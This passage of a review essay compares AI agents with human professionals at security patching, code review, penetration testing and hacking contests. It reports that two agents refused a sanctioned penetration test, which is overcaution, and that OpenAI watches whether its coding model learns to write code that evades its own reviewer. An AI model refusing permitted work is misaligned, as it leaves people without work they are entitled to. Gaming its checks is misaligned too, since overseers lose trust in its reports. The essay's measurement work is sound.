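*Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence from real software. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. It tested whether each patch removed the cause of the flaw and whether it broke anything, and forwarded only those that passed both tests. That is far more fixes than Repairnator's five, and they had to work in real projects. But CodeMender's success rate can't be calculated without the number of fixes it attempted.

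Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also do well on at least one test of security repair. Lbath and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of the real, published vulnerabilities in a benchmark, compared with 81% to 84% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. So the ability to write these patches has spread well beyond the most expensive models. Patches can still pass checks like this benchmark's and be wrong, as experts found with repairs in DARPA's second contest.

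OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the company's "Defense Factory", in which agents find flaws, reproduce them and write repairs. Agents wrote all the patches and tested them against running copies of the affected services. OpenAI later rolled back 0.53% of the patches. It does not say how many there were, but that rate is only possible with at least 187.

People were still heavily involved in the operation. More than 250 took part in the initial campaign, and OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* says that tested patches go to reviewers. It also describes a similar project at the financial company Ramp, where agents fixed about 100 issues in six days and people reviewed the patches. The agents may have written each patch autonomously, but the 0.53% rate covers only patches that passed review, so it doesn't show how many the reviewers rejected.

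Lbath and colleagues rate the Defense Factory's patches as matching an expert's, based on this figure. That rating may be too generous, because companies usually withdraw a patch when it breaks something, which people notice quickly. A patch that leaves part of a vulnerability open can stay in place for years. In an earlier study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had failed to remove the vulnerability completely. The two figures count different mistakes, so the lower one does not show that agents repair software better than people do.

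### What the separate results imply

Researchers could measure the gap in repair by giving the same bugs to developers with ordinary tools, developers with an agent, and an agent alone, then having maintainers judge all the patches without knowing who or what produced them. CentaurEval tested all three arrangements on programming tasks, but its designers chose tasks that models of the time almost always failed. METR's studies are closer to ordinary work, but they tested the agent separately and used models from 2025.

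These results are enough to show why the value of an agent can change quickly. Suppose a developer needs time *H* to write a patch by hand and time *r* to review one from an agent. The agent's patch is good enough with probability *q*. If it is not, the developer discards it and starts again. The average time with the agent is

*r* + (1 − *q*)*H*

which is less than *H* only if *q* > *r*/*H*.

The tasks METR gave its agent took people about 78 minutes. If review takes 20 minutes, asking the agent first saves time only when its success rate, *q*, is above 26%. In early 2025, when *q* was near zero, a developer who always asked first would have taken about 26% longer. The developer would save 24% of the time at a success rate of 50%, and 64% at a rate of 90%. The slowdown in METR's first trial is therefore compatible with large savings from a later model, even if developers review patches no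 faster.

At 90%, the average task takes about 28 minutes, 20 of which are review. A better agent can save at most eight more minutes, unless its patches are also easier to check or someone accepts them without reading them. The calculation assumes that the developer recognises every bad patch. The alias patch in Hypothesis was missing a rule that the request did not reveal. If the tests had been slightly weaker, no failing test would have revealed it either, and the developer would have had to notice the omission unaided.

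## Reviewing code

In most software projects, someone other than the author reads each patch before the project merges it. This *code review* is often the last chance to notice a mistake that no test covers, like the missing rule in Hypothesis. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) puts code review at 10–15% of developers' time.

### What reviewers and their tools do

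Reviewers look for bugs and security flaws, but most of the issues they raise are about code that would be hard to understand or change later. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis in which 77% of the issues were of this kind and 23% concerned code that did the wrong thing.

Review also spreads knowledge, which *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) counts among the main purposes of code review. An engineer who reviews a colleague's patch to the image library learns how the library reserves memory and can repair that code after the colleague has left. By approving the patch, she also shares responsibility for it.

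Narrow automated tools have long done parts of code review. A *linter* checks code for breaches of style rules and simple mistakes, such as an unused variable. A static analyser might warn that multiplying a picture's width by its height could produce too large a number. It may not be able to determine whether another part of the program already rejects such pictures, so an engineer has to check.

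Each warning therefore costs time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an account of OpenAI's review agent, give a formula for whether a finding is worth showing to a person. It works equally well for a static analyser's warnings. If a finding is correct with probability *p*, then

value = *p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

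Suppose catching a real flaw saves five hours, checking a report takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. Then reports are worth showing if more than about one in ten is correct. A remark about a misspelt comment, which saves perhaps five minutes, isn't worth 15 minutes of checking even if it is always right. Linters can still handle style well because many correct the code themselves, so people have almost nothing to check.

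### The CriticGPT experiment

In 2024, OpenAI compared how well people, a model, and people working with the model reviewed the same code. The company trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from contractors, who found its mistakes harder to spot as it improved. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to comment on ChatGPT's Python code.

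The researchers used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The second set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier contractor had noticed. These were more natural, but less serious and easier to find.

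The contractors who reviewed the code reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code and consult manuals, so they were roughly a human-plus-tool team. In the assisted version, the form was pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments, which the contractor could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

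CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred its reviews more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, which gave it an advantage on them, but ordinary ChatGPT, without that training, also caught many more of them than the contractors did.

McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they did not know particular Python libraries. They are sure that some people could have beaten the models. The models therefore had higher recall than the reviewers OpenAI employed, but perhaps would not have had higher recall than the best reviewers available.

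CriticGPT also invented bugs far more often than people did. The assisted teams caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, though still more than people working without it. This fits how the contractors edited CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments, which can remove invented bugs, but rarely added any, which is the only way to catch a bug that CriticGPT missed.

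Teams of people and CriticGPT caught as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but invented more than people alone. The researchers could make CriticGPT list more or fewer problems by generating many possible reviews and choosing among them with an adjustable bonus for length. Longer reviews caught more bugs but also invented more. The synergy was in this trade-off, where the teams achieved a better combination of bugs caught and bugs invented than CriticGPT did at any of the settings tested.

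Whether a person, a model or a team of both does best depends on how much of a burden false reports are. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the person reports four real bugs and one false one, the model eight and six, and the team seven and three. Each one's score is the number of real bugs minus *w* times the number of false ones, where *w* is the burden of a false report relative to the value of a real one. The team scores highest if *w* is between a third and one and a half. The model alone scores highest if *w* is lower, as for an attacker, and the person alone does if it is higher, as for a busy volunteer.

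The experiment used short pieces of code rather than real projects with many connected files. CriticGPT also did not significantly help contractors with hard competition problems, where they had 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two solutions and could not run the code.

### Reviewers with and without AI comments

Tufano and colleagues tested whether AI comments helped developers review code. The 29 developers, who had programmed for 11 years on average, carried out 72 reviews of short programs containing planted problems. They did some reviews without AI comments and started others from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they got a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but told the developers was produced by AI.

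The developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 reported. Its help increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones. It also didn't save them time. They mostly commented on lines GPT-4 had already flagged, whereas developers without its comments looked in many different places.

Even the perfect reviews saved no time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This result should be less dated than the others, since it doesn't depend on how good GPT-4 was. However, the longest program had only 528 lines. Knowing where to look could save much more time in a large change that nobody can read closely in full.

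AI slowed reviewers down in a trial at Meta, reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). The AI wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments, and reviewers who could see these patches took longer because they felt responsible for checking them too. The delay disappeared when Meta hid the patches from reviewers unless they chose to open them.

### Review agents on real projects

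By 2025, many projects let an agent post comments directly on proposed changes. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers acted on far fewer comments from early AI tools than from people. Later agents seem to have done better, according to Cynthia and colleagues, who studied 54,713 comments on open-source Python projects, and to OpenAI's own figures:

| Reviewer | What the study counted | Share of comments |
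|---|---|---|
| People (*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*) | Led to a code change | 60% |
| Early AI tools (same study) | Led to a code change | 0.9–19.2% |
| GitHub Copilot (Cynthia and colleagues) | Somebody marked as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor (same study) | Somebody marked as resolved | 67.2% |
| OpenAI's Codex (same study) | Somebody marked as resolved | 54.8% |
| Codex at OpenAI (Trębacz and colleagues) | Led to a code change | 52.7% |

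The figures are not directly comparable. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, which makes the middle three rates look better. But some developers accept a comment and never mark it as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that developers had accepted the agent's suggestion in 114 of them. In another 112, the developers had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the agent was wrong.

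A high acceptance rate also doesn't show how many bugs an agent misses. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers but spotted only 10% of the issues the humans raised.

Newer models miss far fewer bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. An agent succeeded if it named the bug in its first five comments. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier.

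Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the projects merged the changes, and people discovered the rest afterwards. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs the reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The test can't measure the gap between the reviewers and the agent, because its designers chose how many bugs of each kind to include, but it does show that people and agents miss different bugs. Using both would have found more than either alone, as long as the agent's comments did not change where people looked.

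The same agents did up to 25.5% worse on code from a large company. More of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project, and the models could not have seen the code in training. The test did not penalise false reports, so an agent could score well while wasting a lot of its users' time.

Patches that already pass their tests are harder to judge. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 such patches, which agents had written for the web framework Django. Stricter tests and a later check by the researchers showed that 55 were wrong. At high effort, Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three models, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. A review typically took less than a minute and cost about 12 cents on average.

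If one patch in six is wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, this reviewer would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%. That is well worth 12 cents, but a project that relied on the reviewer alone would still merge many wrong patches. The true result may be better, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the bug report may not have required what the stricter tests checked. The reviewer may have been right to accept some of those.

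AI companies already use such reviewers on their own work. Trębacz and colleagues report that an agent reviews every proposed change at OpenAI. They gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a slow or noisy tool. They report seeing fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes but give no figures, and they warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic built into Google's coding agent Jules that examines each change before a person sees it.

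### Whether human review is the bottleneck

Agents can write patches faster than people can read them. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which 806 open-source projects added 281% more lines of code in the first month after adopting Cursor's agent, although the increase faded after two months. They also cite data from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. If such a team also doubled its number of changes, its total review time would nearly quadruple.

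AI-written code may also need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. That is much smaller than the 91% increase in review time, so most of the extra time probably has other causes, such as larger changes.

Some organisations have responded by dropping human review, as Gwern's argument predicts. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a company whose managers told developers to double their output with AI. The review load rose just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research showing that many AI-generated changes receive no review at all. Somebody may still have read the code before submitting it, but human review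 can't delay changes that skip it.

The main objection is that review does more than find bugs. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) argue that careful review builds a sense of ownership and passes on knowledge, and that automating it undermines both. These are opinions, not measurements, but they identify a harm that tests of bug finding leave out. If the image library's engineers approve patches they haven't read, they may work faster for a year and then struggle when an agent's repair fails and they have to understand the code quickly. They would also be less able to tell when the agent is wrong, and so less likely to improve on its answers. An engineer is also still responsible if a bad patch reaches users.

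Developers interviewed for *Level Up!* hoped that using their attention better would free them to review important, high-level matters. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* similarly recommends more review for complex changes, where agents miss more bugs. Focusing human review on complex changes would save less time than it first appears to, because those changes also take people longest to review. If simple changes make up 80% of changes but only 40% of human reviewing time, giving all of them to an agent saves 40% of that time.

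### When one model writes and reviews

OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this makes review much less useful. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of flaws will together miss 9% if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if they overlook the same flaws. An author and a reviewer can also share blind spots. If a model writes a flaw into the image library because it doesn't account for very large pictures, it may miss that flaw when it reviews the patch.

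OpenAI's results are consistent with a modest effect of this kind. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on code written by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code, especially when it had little computing time. Trębacz and colleagues still consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. They also monitor whether the model is learning to write code that gets past its own checks.

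Shared blind spots are one possible explanation, but Codex may also avoid the easy mistakes that people make, leaving bugs that are harder for any reviewer to find. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have two models write code and each review both sets. If each model missed more of the bugs in its own code than the other model did, shared blind spots would be the more likely cause.

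The direct comparisons so far are limited. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), Codex and Claude Opus reviewed the same change, and each found problems that the other missed. But only one could run the code, they had different budgets, and no one ran the same model twice to see how much its findings varied by chance. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that errors recurred when models from one company checked code, but its records could not show whether they were the same errors.

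Models from different companies may also miss the same errors because they learned from the same public code. In the Django study, Opus appeared to rely on its memory of the project's published fix in 107 of its 270 reviews. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews and 46% in the others. Harder patches could explain the difference, but a model that remembers the right fix may also overlook small differences between that fix and the patch it is reviewing.

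A human reviewer may not be independent of the AI either. In Tufano's experiment, developers mostly looked at the code the AI had commented on. Reading the code before opening the AI's comments would avoid this.

Giving the reviewer new evidence may help more than adding another model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites a test in which several models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks that used independent sources approved 22.9%. For the image library, new evidence could be a written rule about the largest picture it must accept. It could also be an input that a fuzzer found to crash the program, since the crash doesn't depend on what the author and reviewer believed about the code.

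## Penetration tests and hacking contests against professionals

The engineers who maintain the image library can read all of its code, but an attacker usually starts with far less, perhaps only the address of a website that uses the library. In a *penetration test*, an organisation pays specialists to start from a similar position, break into its systems and report how they did it. Researchers can give an agent the same job and compare it directly with professionals.

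### Ten professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested both groups on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals were each paid a flat fee of $2,000. Four of them had previously found serious flaws in software with at least 500,000 users. Each professional had access to the network for four days and worked alone for up to ten hours, using scanners, scripts and other ordinary tools.

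The researchers also ran six existing agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a list of tasks and assigns them to up to eight sub-agents at a time. A separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. When the supervisor ends a session, the scaffold summarises the work and starts another, so it can run for many hours. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours each and counted only the first ten hours. Somebody watched every run and could stop it, but did not steer it.

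Each valid flaw earned

score = severity + difficulty of finding it + difficulty of exploiting it

The researchers scored each flaw by adding points for its severity, 8 for a critical flaw and 1 for a trivial one, to two ratings from 1 to 10 for how hard it was to find and how hard it was to exploit. If a tester confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation rating instead of adding the full rating. A critical flaw rated 2 to find and 5 to exploit was therefore worth 15 points if the tester exploited it and 9 if not.

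| Place out of 15 | Tester | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

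The professionals averaged 61.2 points. The better version of ARTEMIS scored about 34 points above that average and about 16 below the best professional, who had begun studying the network before the official start.

ARTEMIS came second, ahead of the next professional by less than the value of one critical flaw. Its rank didn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it also came second on severity alone and third on both difficulty and the number of valid reports. The professional in fourth place had the highest severity score, but ranked lower overall because the formula penalises flaws that a tester doesn't exploit. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for statistical tests.

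ARTEMIS raised false alarms far more often than the professionals did. Seven of the 22 reports from its two versions failed the check, compared with two of the professionals' 71, one of which was rejected as a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password and received a code that normally means success, but the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

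ARTEMIS also missed a serious flaw because it works by typing commands, without a screen. Eight of the ten professionals gained control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page, while ARTEMIS reported only minor faults in the same system and moved on. The same limitation helped it on an older server. Modern browsers would not open the server's outdated page, so the professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

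The researchers later gave ARTEMIS varying amounts of help finding four flaws that it had missed but people had found. It succeeded in eight of 20 trials and found each flaw at least once. It could evidently carry out the attacks but often failed to identify where to look. It also tended to report a flaw and move on, whereas the best professionals used one flaw to get further into the network.

Together the professionals found 49 different flaws, but only one or two people found each of most of these. The best professional found barely a quarter of the total. On a network this large, a second tester, whether human or AI, would probably have found more additional flaws than any improvement to the first.

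### The effect of the scaffold, and what it cost

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, came seventh when run in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex and last in CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold. Three of the six existing agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and the third got stuck exploring the network. The models behind the two agents that refused never did so when run in ARTEMIS. Testing only the existing agents would have suggested that AI did worse than eight of the ten professionals.

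Much of the difference may come from how long each agent kept working. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for all ten hours. On Cybench, a set of short contest problems, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. The scaffold seems to have mattered because the job was long and the network large. Restarting Codex whenever it stopped would have shown how much of ARTEMIS's advantage came from better organisation and how much from working longer.

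Accounts of the study often compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, with 55% of its reports valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, the cost per valid flaw works out at about $30 for the $18 version, $66 for the $59 version and $87 for an average professional at $60 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of the person who watched each run and of the time the university's staff spent rejecting false reports.

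Two features of the test limit how well it predicts ordinary work. A penetration test usually lasts one or two weeks, but the professionals had only ten hours and were still reporting new flaws throughout. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Real defences could hinder either side more, depending on how much suspicious traffic each produces.

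### XBOW's results for its own product

The company XBOW sells an autonomous penetration tester, also called XBOW, and has compared it with human professionals. The company asked penetration-testing firms to write 104 new web challenges, each with a hidden flag to recover. It then hired five testers, from a junior to a principal with more than 20 years' experience, and gave them 40 hours. The company reports that its system and the principal tester each solved 85% of the challenges. The next-best person solved 59%, and the five people together solved 87.5%.

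The system took 28 minutes, or about 16 seconds per challenge if it worked on one at a time, so it almost certainly worked on many at once. That speed helps a customer who wants a quick answer, but judging the system's efficiency would also require knowing the computing cost.

Although the principal tester and XBOW scored equally overall, the tester did best on the hard challenges and XBOW on the easy and medium ones. Each must therefore have solved some that the other missed, so together they would have solved more than either did alone.

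These challenges can no longer distinguish good systems from one another. FireCompass, another vendor, says its agent solved 100 of the 104 on the first attempt and the rest after retries. The challenges were new when XBOW used them, but later models may have learned from published solutions.

XBOW then entered its system on HackerOne, a website that hosts companies' bug bounties. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that the system reached first place on the US leaderboard and then, for the second quarter of 2025, on the global one. The targets were real, and the companies that owned them judged the reports, so XBOW had much less control over the result than in its own test.

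XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes for 886 closed reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed by the company | 130 |
| Accepted as real, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

If duplicates count as genuine, 641 of the 886 reports (72%) described real flaws. This is the right figure for judging whether the system recognises flaws. For a company that wants to learn about new flaws, the figure is 49%, because duplicates describe flaws that had already been reported. XBOW also says that many of the "informative" reports described problems that the companies' rules excluded, so some of those reports may have been technically correct.

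XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's rules for automated tools required, and helped the system interpret the companies' rules about what it could test. The 72% is therefore the precision of the system and its reviewers together, and XBOW doesn't say how many findings the reviewers discarded.

First place is also weak evidence of skill on any one target. A system that can scan thousands of websites at once can collect points from far more sites than a person can, and the ranking doesn't adjust for time or money. HackerOne has since changed its leaderboard to distinguish individual hackers from groups that use AI. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* describes separate measures of accuracy and severity. These would allow a better comparison than rank if both XBOW and human hackers published them.

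### Ten challenges based on real break-ins

To examine how much agents depend on clear instructions, the security company Wiz and the AI testing laboratory Irregular built ten websites modelled on real incidents. An experienced tester solved all ten before any agent tried them. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* reports that 2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google solved the same nine. Each success cost less than $10, including failed attempts. On three of the nine, the models succeeded in only 30–60% of runs, but an attacker can usually try again.

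When the researchers gave the agents the whole domain and let them choose where to look, the agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between targets, while the human tester concentrated on promising ones. The one challenge that no agent solved required searching public records outside the target website, which none of the agents did.

Wiz also describes a real incident in which an agent searched for an hour without finding the cause, and a person then found it in about five minutes. The agent's mistake was to search only the short list of places Wiz had given it, which came from a limited scan. The comparison favors the person, who had watched the agent fail and started with a scan nearly six times as large.

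Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) compared less than $50 in model costs with close to $100,000 for human researchers. The $100,000 probably comes from the rewards for the original discoveries, which Wiz lists and which add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the challenge the agents failed. As with DARPA's comparison, such rewards don't measure the cost of the labour.

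### Fast starts in the contests of 2025

Capture-the-flag contests are easier to arrange than penetration tests, and many more people enter them. In April 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, and the training company Hack The Box ran a contest in which AI teams and human teams attempted the same 20 challenges. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the eight AI teams solved 19 challenges and that the best of them finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams. An agent built on Claude Code came second among the AI teams, according to the organisers' paper, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). Claude Code refused the university test, so its instructions and setting clearly affect what it will do.

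The agents had a 50% chance of solving challenges that took the best human teams about 78 minutes (The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*). AI systems have done poorly in harder contests. Mayhem came last against people at DEF CON in 2016, and in April 2025 Anthropic's Claude could not solve any challenges in the qualifying round for the same contest.

Two months later, Claude entered a contest for technology companies and solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it fourth out of about 180 teams. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th, Anthropic reports. The ranking after one hour would have suggested that Claude had a clear advantage over the typical team, while the final ranking suggests a much smaller one.

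CAI, an agent from the company Alias Robotics, followed a similar course in a 48-hour contest on industrial control systems. Its developers, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, report in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that it reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. The fastest human team took more than five hours to reach that score and was only ten minutes behind CAI. CAI led after seven hours but finished sixth. Its developers give as one reason for the lower final place that they switched it off after 24 hours, but by then it had scored no points for almost four hours.

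### NeuroGrid

In November 2025, Hack The Box ran a much larger contest, NeuroGrid, with separate competitions for AI teams and human-only teams. Both gave teams 72 hours to solve the same 36 challenges. In all, 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* puts the AI teams' solve rate at 3.2 times that of the human-only teams.

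These were assisted teams, because people oversaw the agents. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), written by the entrant who came fifth, describes one example of this oversight. 0ca solved no challenges by hand, but started the agents, switched between models and told agents that gave up to try something new. On five challenges, 0ca worked with an agent more interactively. Other teams may have intervened more or less, so the results can't show what the agents would have done alone.

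Several different solve rates are in circulation:

| Teams compared | AI teams | Human-only teams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active teams that solved anything | 73% | 46% | 1.6 |
| Share of challenges solved by those teams | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |
| All active teams, averaged by challenge | | | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | | | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | | | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | | | 1.69 |

The first three rows are consistent. If the 27% and 16% count only teams that solved at least one challenge, including the other teams lowers them to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of roughly 2.7. Hack The Box gets 3.2 by averaging the ratios for each challenge, which gives more weight to challenges that few people solved. For example, suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 4% of the time, while human teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The two ratios average 3, but the AI teams solve only 2.1 times as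 many challenges overall.

A Hack The Box press release describes the 16% as the solve rate of "top human-only teams", which is almost certainly wrong. The briefing applies the figure to every team that solved at least one challenge, and 16% of 36 challenges is fewer than six. The ratio of 1.7 for those teams is close to the 1.69 for the top 5% only by coincidence.

People also chose which competition to enter. More than half of the active human teams solved nothing, which suggests that many were beginners or lost interest. Someone who has connected an agent to the contest's systems is probably more committed, and the AI competition offered $50,000 in AI credits to its leading teams. Part of the 3.2 figure therefore reflects who took part. Comparing only the top 5% removes many casual entrants, but it leaves just six AI teams and 48 human teams. The briefing also doesn't explain how the organisers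 kept the human-only teams from using AI.

The AI teams' advantage was largest on medium challenges, at 3.89, and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. There were eight times as many human teams as AI teams, so the best human team was more likely to be exceptional. Comparing the best teams is therefore weak evidence about the two groups overall.

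Together, the 120 AI teams solved 33 challenges, only one more than the winning AI team solved alone, even though they used many different scaffolds and several companies' models. The top human team solved all three challenges that the AI teams missed, two of them hard and one medium. 0ca suspects that poor tools are part of the reason, since two of the three required a debugger whose long output quickly fills a model's working memory.

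Whether AI teams were faster than human teams depended heavily on skill. Among the top 5%, AI teams solved challenges about four times as fast as human teams. Weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human ones, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, according to IT Brief New Zealand. An agent evidently saved time for people who could tell when it was going wrong, which matches Malone's suggestion that skilled people are better at knowing when to trust the AI.

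### Contests and tests in 2026

By 2026 so many contestants were using AI that rankings had become hard to interpret. In picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's contest for students and other learners, the top 50 teams all solved every challenge. In the five previous years, the teams ranked sixth to fiftieth had solved between 71% and 92% of the hard ones. Half of the hard challenges were first solved within five minutes, compared with about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, although their records don't show who used it.

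Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams allowed entrants to register agents alongside people. Seventeen of the top 25 teams did, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three the year before. The agents' accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, but people on the same teams could presumably ask a model for help too. Teams that were already strong may have been more likely to adopt agents, and Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused their success.

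*해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that an AI competing on its own reached the July 2026 final of Codegate, a leading international hacking contest in Seoul, and came 18th in the general division. That is a modest result against the other finalists, but much better than failing every challenge in DEF CON's qualifying round 15 months earlier.

In a study by the research organisation RAND, people who used AI for hacking tasks did not do significantly better than people who didn't, and almost never solved the harder ones. In a later RAND paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested agents from April 2026 working without help and concluded that they make cyberattacks available to far more people, including those without expertise. Part of the change must come from better models, but an agent also removes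 the need for a novice to understand the model's advice and carry it out correctly, which participants in many studies of people working with AI have struggled to do.

In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks, that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The best agent on the university network used models more than a year older and came within 16 points of the best professional. Repeating the university test with current models would very likely favour the agents more, but the professionals would also have better AI available, and to make the test fair, the organisers would have to decide whether to let them use it.

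## A fuzzer and a language model on Chrome's JavaScript engine

In DARPA's 2025 final, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted. Google has since compared a much more specialised fuzzer with a language-model agent on unplanted flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript in web pages. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) uses Chrome's bug tracker to count the flaws each tool reported between April and September 2026. Groß works for Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, which helped build both tools.

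### How each tool searches

V8 uses a *just-in-time compiler* to translate frequently run parts of a program into machine code while the program is running. To make that code fast, the compiler leaves out safety checks that its analysis finds unnecessary. If the analysis is wrong about a check, a web page may be able to read or overwrite memory it should not reach.

The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, writes JavaScript programs, runs them in the engine and records any crashes. Random changes to a program's text usually break its grammar or make no difference to what it does. According to *Clutch Control* (2025), a paper on speeding up such fuzzers, Fuzzilli therefore changes a simplified form of the program, based on how the compiler interprets JavaScript. For example, it might replace an addition with a multiplication, and the program would still run. According to *PatchFuzz* (2025), Fuzzilli also needs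 no example programs to start from because it can generate its own.

Experts have put a great deal of knowledge into this narrow tool and its descendants. *Clutch Control* describes two fuzzers that other researchers built on Fuzzilli to find errors that cause no crash. One, FuzzJIT, compares a program's output before and after compilation, since a difference indicates a compiler bug.

Once a day, Google prompts its agent, BigSleep, to review the latest changes to V8 and write a test program for any bug it finds. BigSleep grew out of an earlier Google project called Naptime. In 2024 it found its first real vulnerability, in the database engine SQLite, and SecurityWeek reported that Google's researchers could not find the same flaw with traditional fuzzing.

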